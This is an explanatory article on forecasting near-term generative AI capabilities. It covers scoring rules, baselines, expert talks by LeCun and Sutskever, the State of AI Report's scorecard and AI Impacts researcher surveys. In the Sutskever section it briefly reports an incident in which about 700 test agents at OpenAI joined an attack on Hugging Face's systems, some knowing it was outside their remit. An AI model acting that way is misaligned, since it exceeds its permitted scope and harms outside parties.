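# Forecasting the near-term capabilities of generative AI models: methods and track record

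## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasts about generative AI predict what generative models will be able to do, usually by a date between a few months and about three years away. A generative model is a computer program that produces text, code, images, audio or video. Developers train it by feeding a large neural network large amounts of existing material and adjusting the network's internal numbers until it predicts that material well. A language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict the next fragment of a text and writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, and many connect it to tools such as a web browser or a code editor so that it can carry out tasks with many steps.

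Developers choose how large a generative AI model will be and what goes into its training, but they don't program in each ability, so they find out what the model can do mainly by testing it. People who have to plan around those abilities want to know about them sooner, and researchers, survey panels and company leaders all offer predictions. These predictions often concern different things, even when the forecasters use the same words.

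### What "capability" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a capability is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One widely used benchmark is MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test appeared in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, compared with roughly 90% for human experts.

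Other forecasts concern a milestone, an event that either happens or does not, such as a model passing a bar examination. Some concern whether a model can finish a piece of work to a standard that an employer would accept. Time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes with a given success rate, is an attempt to measure this. The broadest forecasts concern effects on the world, such as how fast programmers work or how many of them have jobs.

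A forecast can be right about how well AI performs on tests and wrong about how much it speeds up work. Suppose someone had predicted in 2023 that AI agents would soon beat human experts on programming tests, and that experienced programmers would therefore work faster with AI by early 2025. The first prediction would have been right, at least for short tasks. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 research engineering benchmark on which agents outperformed human experts when time was short, though the humans made better use of longer time budgets. The second prediction would have done badly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI tools than without them, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial covered only the tools of early 2025 and one kind of programmer.

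A new technology can take decades to have measurable effects. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish the date when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from the date when people use it widely and the date when its effects on society become measurable. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. Software can spread much faster than electric motors did (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delays may be shorter for AI.

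### From a remark to a checkable forecast

A checkable forecast names a quantity or event and a date, gives a probability or an interval, and has resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding whether it came true. Sarma and colleagues give "Will an AI system score above 90 percent on MMLU by 2025?" as an example of a well-specified question, and it needs only a probability to become a checkable forecast. They contrast it with a question about when systems will reach human-level general intelligence. Honest judges could disagree for years about whether that had happened.

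Most public predictions start out closer to the second kind. Suppose a conference speaker makes the familiar claim that in two years, anyone will be able to make a film by typing a sentence. "Film" might mean a ten-second clip or a feature, so the question writer sets a minimum length of 80 minutes. "By typing a sentence" becomes one written instruction of at most 200 words, with no human editing afterwards. "Anyone" becomes a product on public sale that makes a film for under $100, and "in two years" becomes 31 December 2028. The speaker didn't specify how good the film has to be, and most later disputes would be about that. One workable rule is that at least half of 200 randomly chosen viewers watch it to the end. The criteria should name who runs this test and cover the case where nobody does. Finally, the speaker adds a probability, such as 30%, because without one readers can't tell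 whether the speaker meant "will" or "might".

This test doesn't capture everything the speaker meant, since a model could pass it with 80 minutes of soothing scenery. Forecasting platforms face the same problem when they ask about general intelligence. Their concrete criteria cover less than the full concept, so they are easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the dates on prediction markets earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

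Even a benchmark score needs to be specified in more detail than it seems to. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, says a score depends jointly on the model, the version of the test, the prompting or agent set-up, the computing budget allowed for answering, the judge and the date. If the criteria don't specify all of these, a forecast can come true merely because, for example, somebody doubled the computing budget. Costa recommends that forecasters state all of them in advance, along with a fixed plan for testing the method against past data.

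### Medians, intervals and calibration

For a quantity such as a benchmark score, a forecaster usually gives a median and an interval. The forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median. A 90% interval normally leaves a 5% chance that the outcome falls below it and a 5% chance that it falls above. A panel's median is instead the middle answer when the members' answers are ranked, and it can look precise even when every member is very unsure.

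A good interval is narrow and still contains the outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) gives a rule that balances the two. For a 90% interval, the rule can be written as a penalty of 0.2 times the width plus 4 times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. If a benchmark score turns out to be 80, a forecast of 50 to 70 gets a penalty of 0.2 × 20 + 4 × 10 = 44, and a forecast of 30 to 90 gets 12. If the score had been 60, the narrow interval would have had a penalty of 4 and the wide one 12.

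Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, and about 90% of the 90% intervals contain the outcome. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way at the US Weather Bureau. It rained after only half of the forecasts that gave an 80% or higher chance of rain.

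Good calibration is easy to achieve on its own. A forecaster who knows that it rains on three days in ten can say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. Gneiting and Raftery therefore say that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. A sharper forecast concentrates more of the probability on fewer outcomes.

### The Brier score and the log score

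Two formulas combine these qualities into one number. The Brier score of a forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score, or log loss, is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. Brier's original version added the squared errors for the event and its absence, so it ranged from 0 to 2, and some authors flip the sign of a score so that higher is better.

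Consider two forecasters who gave an event chances of 3% and 9%, and a third who shrugged and said 50%.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.94 | 0.001 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| 9% | 0.83 | 0.008 | 2.4 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The numbers are close to a real case. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments) had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field had given it 8.6%, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

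When the event happens, both forecasters do badly, and their Brier scores are about equal. Their log losses differ by about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3, because the second forecaster gave the event three times the chance. The log score is harsher at the extremes, since a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong has a Brier score of 1 but an infinite log loss.

This one event doesn't show, on either score, that 9% was the better judgement. Each time such an event fails to happen, the 3% forecaster's Brier score is better than the 9% forecaster's by about 0.007. Each time one happens, it is worse by about 0.113, which cancels the advantage from about sixteen non-events. Over the long run, 3% scores better if such events happen less than 6% of the time, and 9% scores better if they happen more often.

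Both rules are *strictly proper*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they believe. Under the Brier score, if the true chance is *t* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *t*(1 − *t*) + (*p* − *t*)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *p* equals *t*. A penalty equal to the plain distance between *p* and the outcome is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% does best to say 0%.

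Gneiting and Raftery show how badly an improper rule can mislead. They took about 16,000 two-day forecasts of air pressure, whose stated uncertainty was known to be too small, and used different scores to choose the factor by which to widen it. Four proper scores gave factors between 1.6 and 2.4, while two improper ones gave 0.05 and 0.02, which would have narrowed the forecasts to near-certainty. A prize can also undermine a proper score. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) discusses football prediction contests at the University of York and points out that when only the winner gets a reward, players in second or third place have reason to gamble instead of submitting their real probabilities.

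### What a forecast has to beat

A Brier score as good as 0.05 takes no skill when only one in twenty of the events happens, because anyone can get it by answering 5% every time. Brier recognized this from the start. In his example of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the days, the forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's doubled scale, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, and the difference is the evidence of skill. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, and MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to rank forecasters who faced different events.

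For questions about technology, two mechanical baselines replace the constant forecast. One is the no-change baseline, which predicts that a quantity will stay where it is. It is hard to beat on slow-moving quantities and on dramatic events, most of which don't happen, but very easy to beat on a benchmark whose scores are rising fast. In 2020 it would have predicted an MMLU score of 43% for 2023, half of what GPT-4 achieved.

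Trend extrapolation, which extends a curve fitted to past data, is a harder baseline to beat. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into a single capability scale and estimated progress at about 0.55 units a year. Extending that line gives a rise of about 1.65 units by October 2028. A forecaster who studies the field for a month and also predicts 1.65 has not improved on the baseline. Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive because it leaves out whatever drives the trend. A scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute, is one attempt to include a driver. Extrapolation can also predict impossible scores, since a straight line through the two MMLU scores would have passed 100% within about a year of GPT-4.

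People lose to these baselines surprisingly often. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament beat neither the no-change rule nor simple extrapolation across the 38 questions with known outcomes, which covered subjects from AI to nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

### Few questions, and questions that move together

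It can take hundreds of questions to reliably tell a better forecaster from a worse one, because luck also affects their scores. MacKay compares a perfect forecaster, who knows the true chance of every event, with one who is always 10 percentage points off. On events with a true chance of 50%, this error worsens the second forecaster's score by only 0.01 per question on average, while chance shifts the gap between the two scores by about 0.1 on any single question. Averaging over *n* questions divides that noise by √*n*, so it takes 100 questions to reduce it to 0.01, the size of the difference in skill. Even then, the worse forecaster gets the better score 16% of the time, and after 400 questions this still happens 2% of the time.

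*Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a simulation by a staff member at the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives a similar result with varied probabilities. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI seldom are. If the results of each pair of questions have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Four questions with a correlation of 0.7 carry as much information as about 1.3 independent questions.

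A much-noticed result of the 2022 tournament comes from four AI questions, three about benchmarks and one about the Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had assigned a probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. All four answers depended heavily on whether language models would improve faster than people then expected, so the gap may reflect one correct judgment counted four times rather than better forecasting overall. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

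The same caution applies to the data people use to make forecasts. Of 71 quantitative results that Costa collected on AI progress, 52 came from a single measurement programme at METR. These 52 results share tasks and fitting methods, so a flaw in one is likely to appear in many of the others.

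## Expert talks and published reviews of the state of the art

Most people come across predictions about AI in a conference talk or an annual review, where a specialist describes what the best systems can do and where the field is heading. These predictions rarely include a probability, and many have no date, so nobody can give them a Brier score. Readers can still examine the reasoning behind them, and some are now old enough to compare with what happened.

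### From selected results to a prediction

A typical talk starts with a few striking results, such as a benchmark score or a video of a robot. The speaker presents them as a trend, explains the trend, and uses the explanation to predict what comes next.

Reviews can mislead through the results they choose to cite. Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, argues that robotics is approaching a breakthrough like the one language models had with GPT-2 in 2019. One piece of evidence is a robot model from the company Skild that scored 66% on unfamiliar tasks after being shown videos of them, while a comparison model given instructions in words scored 9%. Skild used its own measure of success, and Benaich is a venture investor who discloses stakes in several companies working on robots and self-driving cars. The result may well be sound, but it doesn't show how the robot performs on tasks that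 Skild left out.

Results also go out of date, sometimes within a single set of slides. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then chief AI scientist at Meta, lectured at Harvard in March 2024. His slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), put the training data of language models at 1 to 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in one place and at 10 trillion in another, probably because one slide was older. Benaich writes that models now approach the maximum score within months on benchmarks meant to challenge them for years, so even slides that are only months old can understate what the best systems do.

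A poor result may reflect the set-up rather than the model. In one coding study that Benaich cites, researchers changed only the tools, context and feedback available to the model GLM-5.1, and its success rate on 100 programming tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. A speaker who had seen only the first number might have attributed the failures to the model. When speakers explain failures, they can mistake a limit of today's models for a limit of the method, and LeCun's lecture contains the best-known example.

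### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Chatbots write one token at a time, which is called *autoregressive* generation. LeCun supposes that every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. LeCun concludes on his slide that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a thread about an earlier version of the slide, copied in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that training can reduce *e* but can't eliminate the problem, and that a solution would require models that are not autoregressive.

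If each token independently has a probability *e* of being wrong, half of all answers contain an error once their length in tokens, *n*, reaches ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *e*). That is 69 tokens, or about 50 English words, for *e* = 1%, and 693 tokens, or about a page, for *e* = 0.1%.

The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the risk of error is the same for every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. In an interview the same month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" but maintained that the drift away from correct answers is exponential.

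A constant risk of error per token is implausible for ordinary text. Suppose that in an answer of 1,000 tokens, ten involve a real choice and carry a 1% risk of error each, while the other 990 are as predictable as the end of a familiar phrase and carry almost none. The answer is then correct about 90% of the time. In general, the probability of a correct answer is the product of (1 − *e*) over all tokens, where *e* is the risk of error for each token. It approaches zero only if the sum of these risks grows without limit as the answer gets longer.

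Allowing for recovery changes the result even more. Miranda proposes treating a system as either on track or off track, with some chance of getting back on track at each step. If the chance of slipping at each step is 1% and the chance of recovering is 10%, the system is on track about 91% of the time, however long it runs. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test and hasn't measured the recovery rate of real systems.

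Some systems also have an outside checker, such as a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. Without checks, a job of 1,000 steps with a 1% risk of error at each step succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If a perfect checker inspects the work after every ten steps and the model redoes any block that fails, each block passes about 90% of the time and the whole job takes about 1,106 steps on average. Real checkers are imperfect and a model may repeat the same mistake, but where good checkers exist, compounding errors add some extra work instead of making long tasks impossible.

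### How models behave on long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses LeCun's formula to reach a more hopeful conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the longest task it can finish with success rate *s* has about ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.5% doubles the longest task the model can finish half the time, from 69 steps to 138, and raising it to 99.9% gives 693. On a benchmark of single-step questions, that whole improvement would be less than one percentage point and look like stagnation. The time horizons METR measures could therefore double about every seven months while scores on short tests flattened.

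The formula supports neither side. Each doubling of task length requires developers to halve the error rate again, and whether they can is an empirical question. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, 86% of runs would still have been free of errors at that point.

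Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes a model's history contained, the more it made at turn 100, and this was also true of larger models. Errors were therefore not independent, and LeCun's formula overestimated these models' accuracy.

Models trained to reason at length before they answer did much better. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Another test measured how many numbers each model could add up in a single turn and still be correct at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, managed at most six. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Under LeCun's assumptions, GPT-5's result corresponds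 to roughly one error in 10,000 steps.

Keeping a running total is much simpler than completing a real project, and Sinha and colleagues say that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. But these reasoning models are still autoregressive. Developers enabled them to complete longer tasks by training them differently and letting them write more before answering, without the redesign LeCun thought was needed.

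LeCun's conclusion has changed less than the evidence offered for it. The 2024 slides list reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models are not good at. He repeated the "doomed" claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. By July 2026 he had left Meta to build a different kind of AI at his own start-up, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he still considered language models a dead end. In October 2026, however, he told an audience in Seoul that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but struggle with the unpredictable physical world. That account comes from IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which relays a report in The Korea Herald.

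Mathematics moved from the list of weaknesses to the list of strengths in two and a half years. The examples of weakness at physical tasks have stayed more accurate. In both 2024 and 2026, LeCun pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere.

LeCun never specified an error rate, a length or a date, so it is hard to say what would have refuted his original argument. Suppose he had predicted in March 2024 that within two years no autoregressive model would get 1,000 steps in a row right in 80% of attempts. GPT-5 would have proved him wrong by September 2025, but he could fairly reply that he never made that prediction.

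### Sutskever on the end of pre-training

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start Safe Superintelligence, gave a widely quoted talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, where a 2014 paper on translation with neural networks received an award. He made several predictions in the talk, which is transcribed in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, and some have held up better than others.

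The most famous prediction came from Ilya Sutskever, who said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". Pre-training is the first stage of training, on huge amounts of existing text. Sutskever argued that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He added that the existing data would still take the field quite far. Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* made the stronger claim that traditional training methods "will no longer suffice".

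Taken literally, the prediction has not come true. Companies still pre-train their models in late 2026 and have extended the method to other kinds of data, as in the 100,000 hours of pre-training behind Skild's robot. A weaker reading, that pre-training would stop being the main source of progress, has more support. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a model to METR's time horizons that treats overall capability as the product of the base model and the reasoning added on top, each following an S-shaped curve. In this fit, progress in base models began to slow in November 2024, about three weeks before the talk, while reasoning kept accelerating until June 2026.

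This is weak evidence, because Ge and colleagues assumed the S-shape and had only 15 leading models to fit. They also fitted a single S-curve to the same data, which placed the turning point in June 2025. This kind of S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the turning point, so the fit implies that time horizons would never much exceed twice their June 2025 level. Models released in 2026 have exceeded that limit. Ge and colleagues had said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast, only showing how fragile exponential forecasts are.

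Sutskever also named three candidates for what would come after pre-training, which he presented as other people's ideas: agents, synthetic data and inference-time compute (letting a model do more computation before it answers). The prediction about inference-time compute was right, but it took little foresight because OpenAI's o1, released three months earlier, already used it. The difference between DeepSeek's two models in Sinha and colleagues' test shows how much it could add. Sutskever said that working out what "synthetic data" means was itself a big challenge, so there is little in that prediction to check.

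AI agents are now in practical use. In 2024 Sutskever described existing systems as only "very very slightly agentic". By August 2026, according to company figures that Benaich cites, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's measured work on developing models, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

For the longer term, Sutskever predicted systems that reason, learn from limited data, don't get confused and are self-aware. He also expected them to become less predictable the more they reason, just as the best chess programs are unpredictable to the best human players. An incident in 2026 bears out this second prediction. During tests at OpenAI, about 700 agents received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and joined an attack on the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Benaich reports that some of them recognised that this was outside their remit and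 joined anyway.

Sutskever's prediction that models will stop getting confused has not yet come true. Benaich still finds the abilities of leading models uneven and judged one of the year's new models a step back from its predecessor. The prediction of self-awareness can't be graded because Sutskever offered no test for it. He told the audience, "I'm not saying how" and "I'm not saying when". Someone planning a budget in December 2024 could have learned from the talk that agents were coming, but not when to expect them.

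### The State of AI Report's scorecard

Benaich's annual State of AI Report is unusual because it grades its own predictions. Since 2018, each edition has ended with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition has marked each one as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. The report's site lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 graded predictions, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The hit rate was 53% before the latest round of grading, in which only two of the ten predictions made in 2025 were hits.

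Most of these predictions concern investments, regulation and company decisions. Twelve are about what AI systems can do, by a strict count of the full list in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, and seven of those twelve predate ChatGPT.

| Made in | Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | DeepMind has a breakthrough in learning to play StarCraft | Hit |
| 2020 | Attention-based networks reach the state of the art in computer vision | Hit |
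| 2020 | DeepMind makes a major breakthrough in biology beyond AlphaFold | Hit |
| 2020 | Facebook makes a major breakthrough in 3D computer vision | Miss |
| 2021 | Agents with transformer-based world models surpass humans in rich games | Hit |
| 2021 | Small hybrid models match the best ImageNet score with a tenth of the parameters | Hit |
| 2021 | DeepMind makes a major breakthrough in the physical sciences | Hit |
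| 2023 | Self-improving agents crush the state of the art in a complex environment | Miss |
| 2024 | An open-source model surpasses OpenAI's o1 on reasoning benchmarks | Hit |
| 2024 | A major conference or workshop accepts an AI-generated paper | Hit |
| 2025 | Agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | Partial |
| 2025 | A Chinese lab takes the lead on a major leaderboard | Hit |

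Nine of the twelve predictions were hits (75%), compared with 42% of the other 57. The review's team found a similar pattern in July 2026, with its predictions about industry and research doing better than those about geopolitics and investment.

But the team grades its own predictions, and two of the nine it counted as correct look generously graded. It counted the one about games because two systems had made progress "in this direction", which is well short of surpassing humans. The one about ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, required a score of 90.9% with a tenth of the parameters, but the model the team cited scored 89.5% with about a fifth. If these two are counted as misses, the success rate falls to 58%, and with only twelve predictions, the remaining lead over the others could easily be luck.

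There are similar problems outside the capability list. In 2023 the team predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of a major chart. It graded this prediction correct, citing a song that had "already" done so and another that reached number 27 in Germany. The team says it never edits the wording of a prediction after publication, but according to a note on its own scorecard, it broadened one in the 2024 edition, about a company acquiring a chip maker, to "acquires or builds". To its credit, the team publishes a reason for every grade, which lets outsiders find these cases.

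### Why a hit rate can't show calibration

Even with perfect grading, the hit rate would not show whether the team's confidence was justified, because the published predictions have no probabilities. If the team thought each one had a 50% chance, it should have expected 34 or 35 hits, and 33 would be excellent calibration. If it thought each had a 90% chance, it should have expected 62 and was badly overconfident. If it thought each had a 20% chance, it should have expected 14 and was far too cautious. With partials counted as failures, the average Brier scores for these three cases would be 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33.

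The team argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the predictions concern unlikely events. That may be true of many, but several hits predicted little change, including that Nvidia's challengers would fail to weaken its position and that global AI governance would not get far beyond voluntary commitments. In October 2024, the team predicted that an open-source model would surpass o1, and DeepSeek-R1 did so within three months. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* calls this perhaps the hardest prediction the team got right. The hit rate gives it the same weight as the prediction about Nvidia's challengers, whereas a probability for each prediction would have distinguished the bold ones from the safe ones.

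### What reviews are good for

Reviews are most reliable when they describe the current state of the field. Two of the best known, Stanford University's AI Index and the International AI Safety Report, mainly do this and don't keep a list of predictions and score them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the Safety Report, and his colleagues also publish shorter updates between editions because the field moves too fast for a yearly report. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about forecasting, writing that annual assessments will come too slowly to inform decisions if the most important capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

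Reviews often predict the right change but the wrong date. When the State of AI team examined its failed predictions, it found that timing was the most common error. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That did not happen in time, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 the team predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked this as a miss a year later, but the prediction subsequently came true. Both forecasts would have helped a government or company prepare, though an investor who bet on the dates would have lost money.

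Predictions that models will hit a ceiling have a different weakness, which is that developers read reviews of what current models do badly and work on the well-known problems next. LeCun's 2024 list was a fair description of the chatbots of the time, but a documented failure is poor evidence that models will still fail in two years unless there is also a reason why the obvious remedies won't work. Benaich goes to the other extreme and expects many of today's weaknesses "to be learned away", without saying which ones or by when.

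## Large surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asks hundreds or thousands of researchers when AI will reach specific milestones and how likely each date is. Talks and reviews, by contrast, give the views of a few prominent people, usually without probabilities. AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the results of the latest round in September 2026. Many questions stayed the same from round to round, and some of the forecasts are now old enough to check.

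### Who answers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the 2023 round, they identified about 21,800 people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people responded (15% of those contacted). In 2022, they wrote to a random half of the authors at two of those conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 responded (17%). The 2016 round surveyed authors from the same two conferences and had 352 respondents (21%). The December 2024 round had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

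The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be especially likely to take part. In 2023 the team also tested a $50 reward on a small pilot group. The reward raised the response rate substantially, so the team offered it to everyone.

### From three numbers to a headline date

In 2023 each respondent received four of 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to. Half gave the number of years until the chance of feasibility reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

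Either way, each respondent gives three years, with a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's answers, starting at zero today and rising towards 100%. They then average the curves year by year. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%.

Averaging probabilities instead of dates makes it easier to include people who answer "never". In 2023 the team recorded that answer as 100 million years, which would have made an average of dates meaningless. In an average of probabilities, such a respondent adds a probability near zero for every year.

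But averaging also mixes uncertainty with disagreement. Suppose three respondents give a milestone a 50% chance of arriving within 5, 20 and 100 years, each with a constant chance per year. Their average curve reaches 50% after 18 years, close to the middle respondent's 20. But it reaches 10% in under 2 years and 80% after 86, while the middle respondent's curve reaches those levels after 3 and 46 years. An average of 10% by some early date could mean that everyone gave the milestone a 10% chance, or that one respondent in ten was certain of it and the rest gave it no chance.

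Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much such choices matter. Replacing the gamma distribution with curves that pass exactly through each respondent's three points made little difference, but the choice of question mattered far more. The survey had two questions about human-level AI, and journalists and commentators had mostly quoted the one with the earlier answer. Adamczewski combined both and used the median respondent instead of the average. By this method, the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Experts disagreed widely about 2048, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60%.

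### How wording changes the answers

The two questions about human-level AI are almost the same: when will unaided machines be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and when will they be able to do so for every *occupation*?

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
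| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. In the 2023 survey, however, the forecast for occupations was 69 years later than the one for tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job, perhaps priest or head of state, just before answering might well lead respondents to give a later date.

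Forecasts also depended heavily on whether the question fixed the years or the probabilities. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who were given years and asked for probabilities. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. The listed years may suggest what a reasonable answer looks like, since a person who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" has to enter a high probability for 10 years to express a belief that AI will arrive soon.

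Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues extended that rate into the future and got a median of 19 years to human level. This is close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations, so the estimate for occupations looks like the outlier.

### Scoring the milestones

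Dates for specific tasks are easier to check. The 2016 round had 32 of them, and later rounds repeated them all:

- **Games:** StarCraft, poker, Angry Birds, two Atari tasks, Go with no more practice games than a human has had, an unfamiliar computer game, and explaining one's own moves.
- **Language:** three kinds of translation, transcribing speech, reading aloud, telephone banking, and three kinds of question answering.
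- **Writing and music:** a history essay, a bestselling novel, a top-40 song, and a fake song by a particular artist.
- **Vision:** recognising an object seen once, sorting new objects into classes, and showing a video scene from a new angle.
- **Robotics:** folding laundry, assembling LEGO, and beating humans in a 5 km race on two legs.
- **Code, mathematics and science:** learning to sort long lists, writing simple Python code, finding the equations that govern a virtual world, winning the Putnam competition for undergraduates, and proving publishable theorems.

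One task was to write an essay for a high-school history class that would get a high grade and pass a plagiarism detector. In 2016 the aggregate forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2026. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays by the end of 2022, and in March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. The plagiarism detectors that respondents knew in 2016 look for copied text, and the model's text was new. AI had therefore achieved the task by March 2023 at the latest, about three years before the forecast date. The task became feasible even earlier under the survey's definition, which allows a lab a year to build the system.

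Half of all events should happen before their median forecast dates if the forecasts are well calibrated, so a forecast should be judged by the pattern across many tasks. Scott Alexander reviewed the 2016 list for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023 and judged that the forecasts had been about right. That seems fair for the time, though part of the accuracy came from errors in opposite directions offsetting each other. AI could write essays earlier than forecast, while a robot that could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee had not arrived by its forecast date. Alexander's assessment also predates the progress of 2024 to 2026.

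Several of the verdicts are disputable. The StarCraft task, for example, required a system to play from video of the screen, as a human does. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top human league in 2019, but it received information directly from the game. Whether it counts depends on whether one cares more about strategy or the stated conditions.

The forecast for writing simple Python code is the hardest to defend. By the summer of 2022 programmers could already buy tools that wrote short sorting programs on request, yet respondents still placed the task in the future. One possible defence is that the question was narrower than it sounds, since the system was to receive only a specification and some examples, whereas the available tools had seen many sorting programs in training. But the forecasts for this task and for the Putnam competition both moved later between the 2022 and 2023 surveys,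 even though GPT-4 came out in between.

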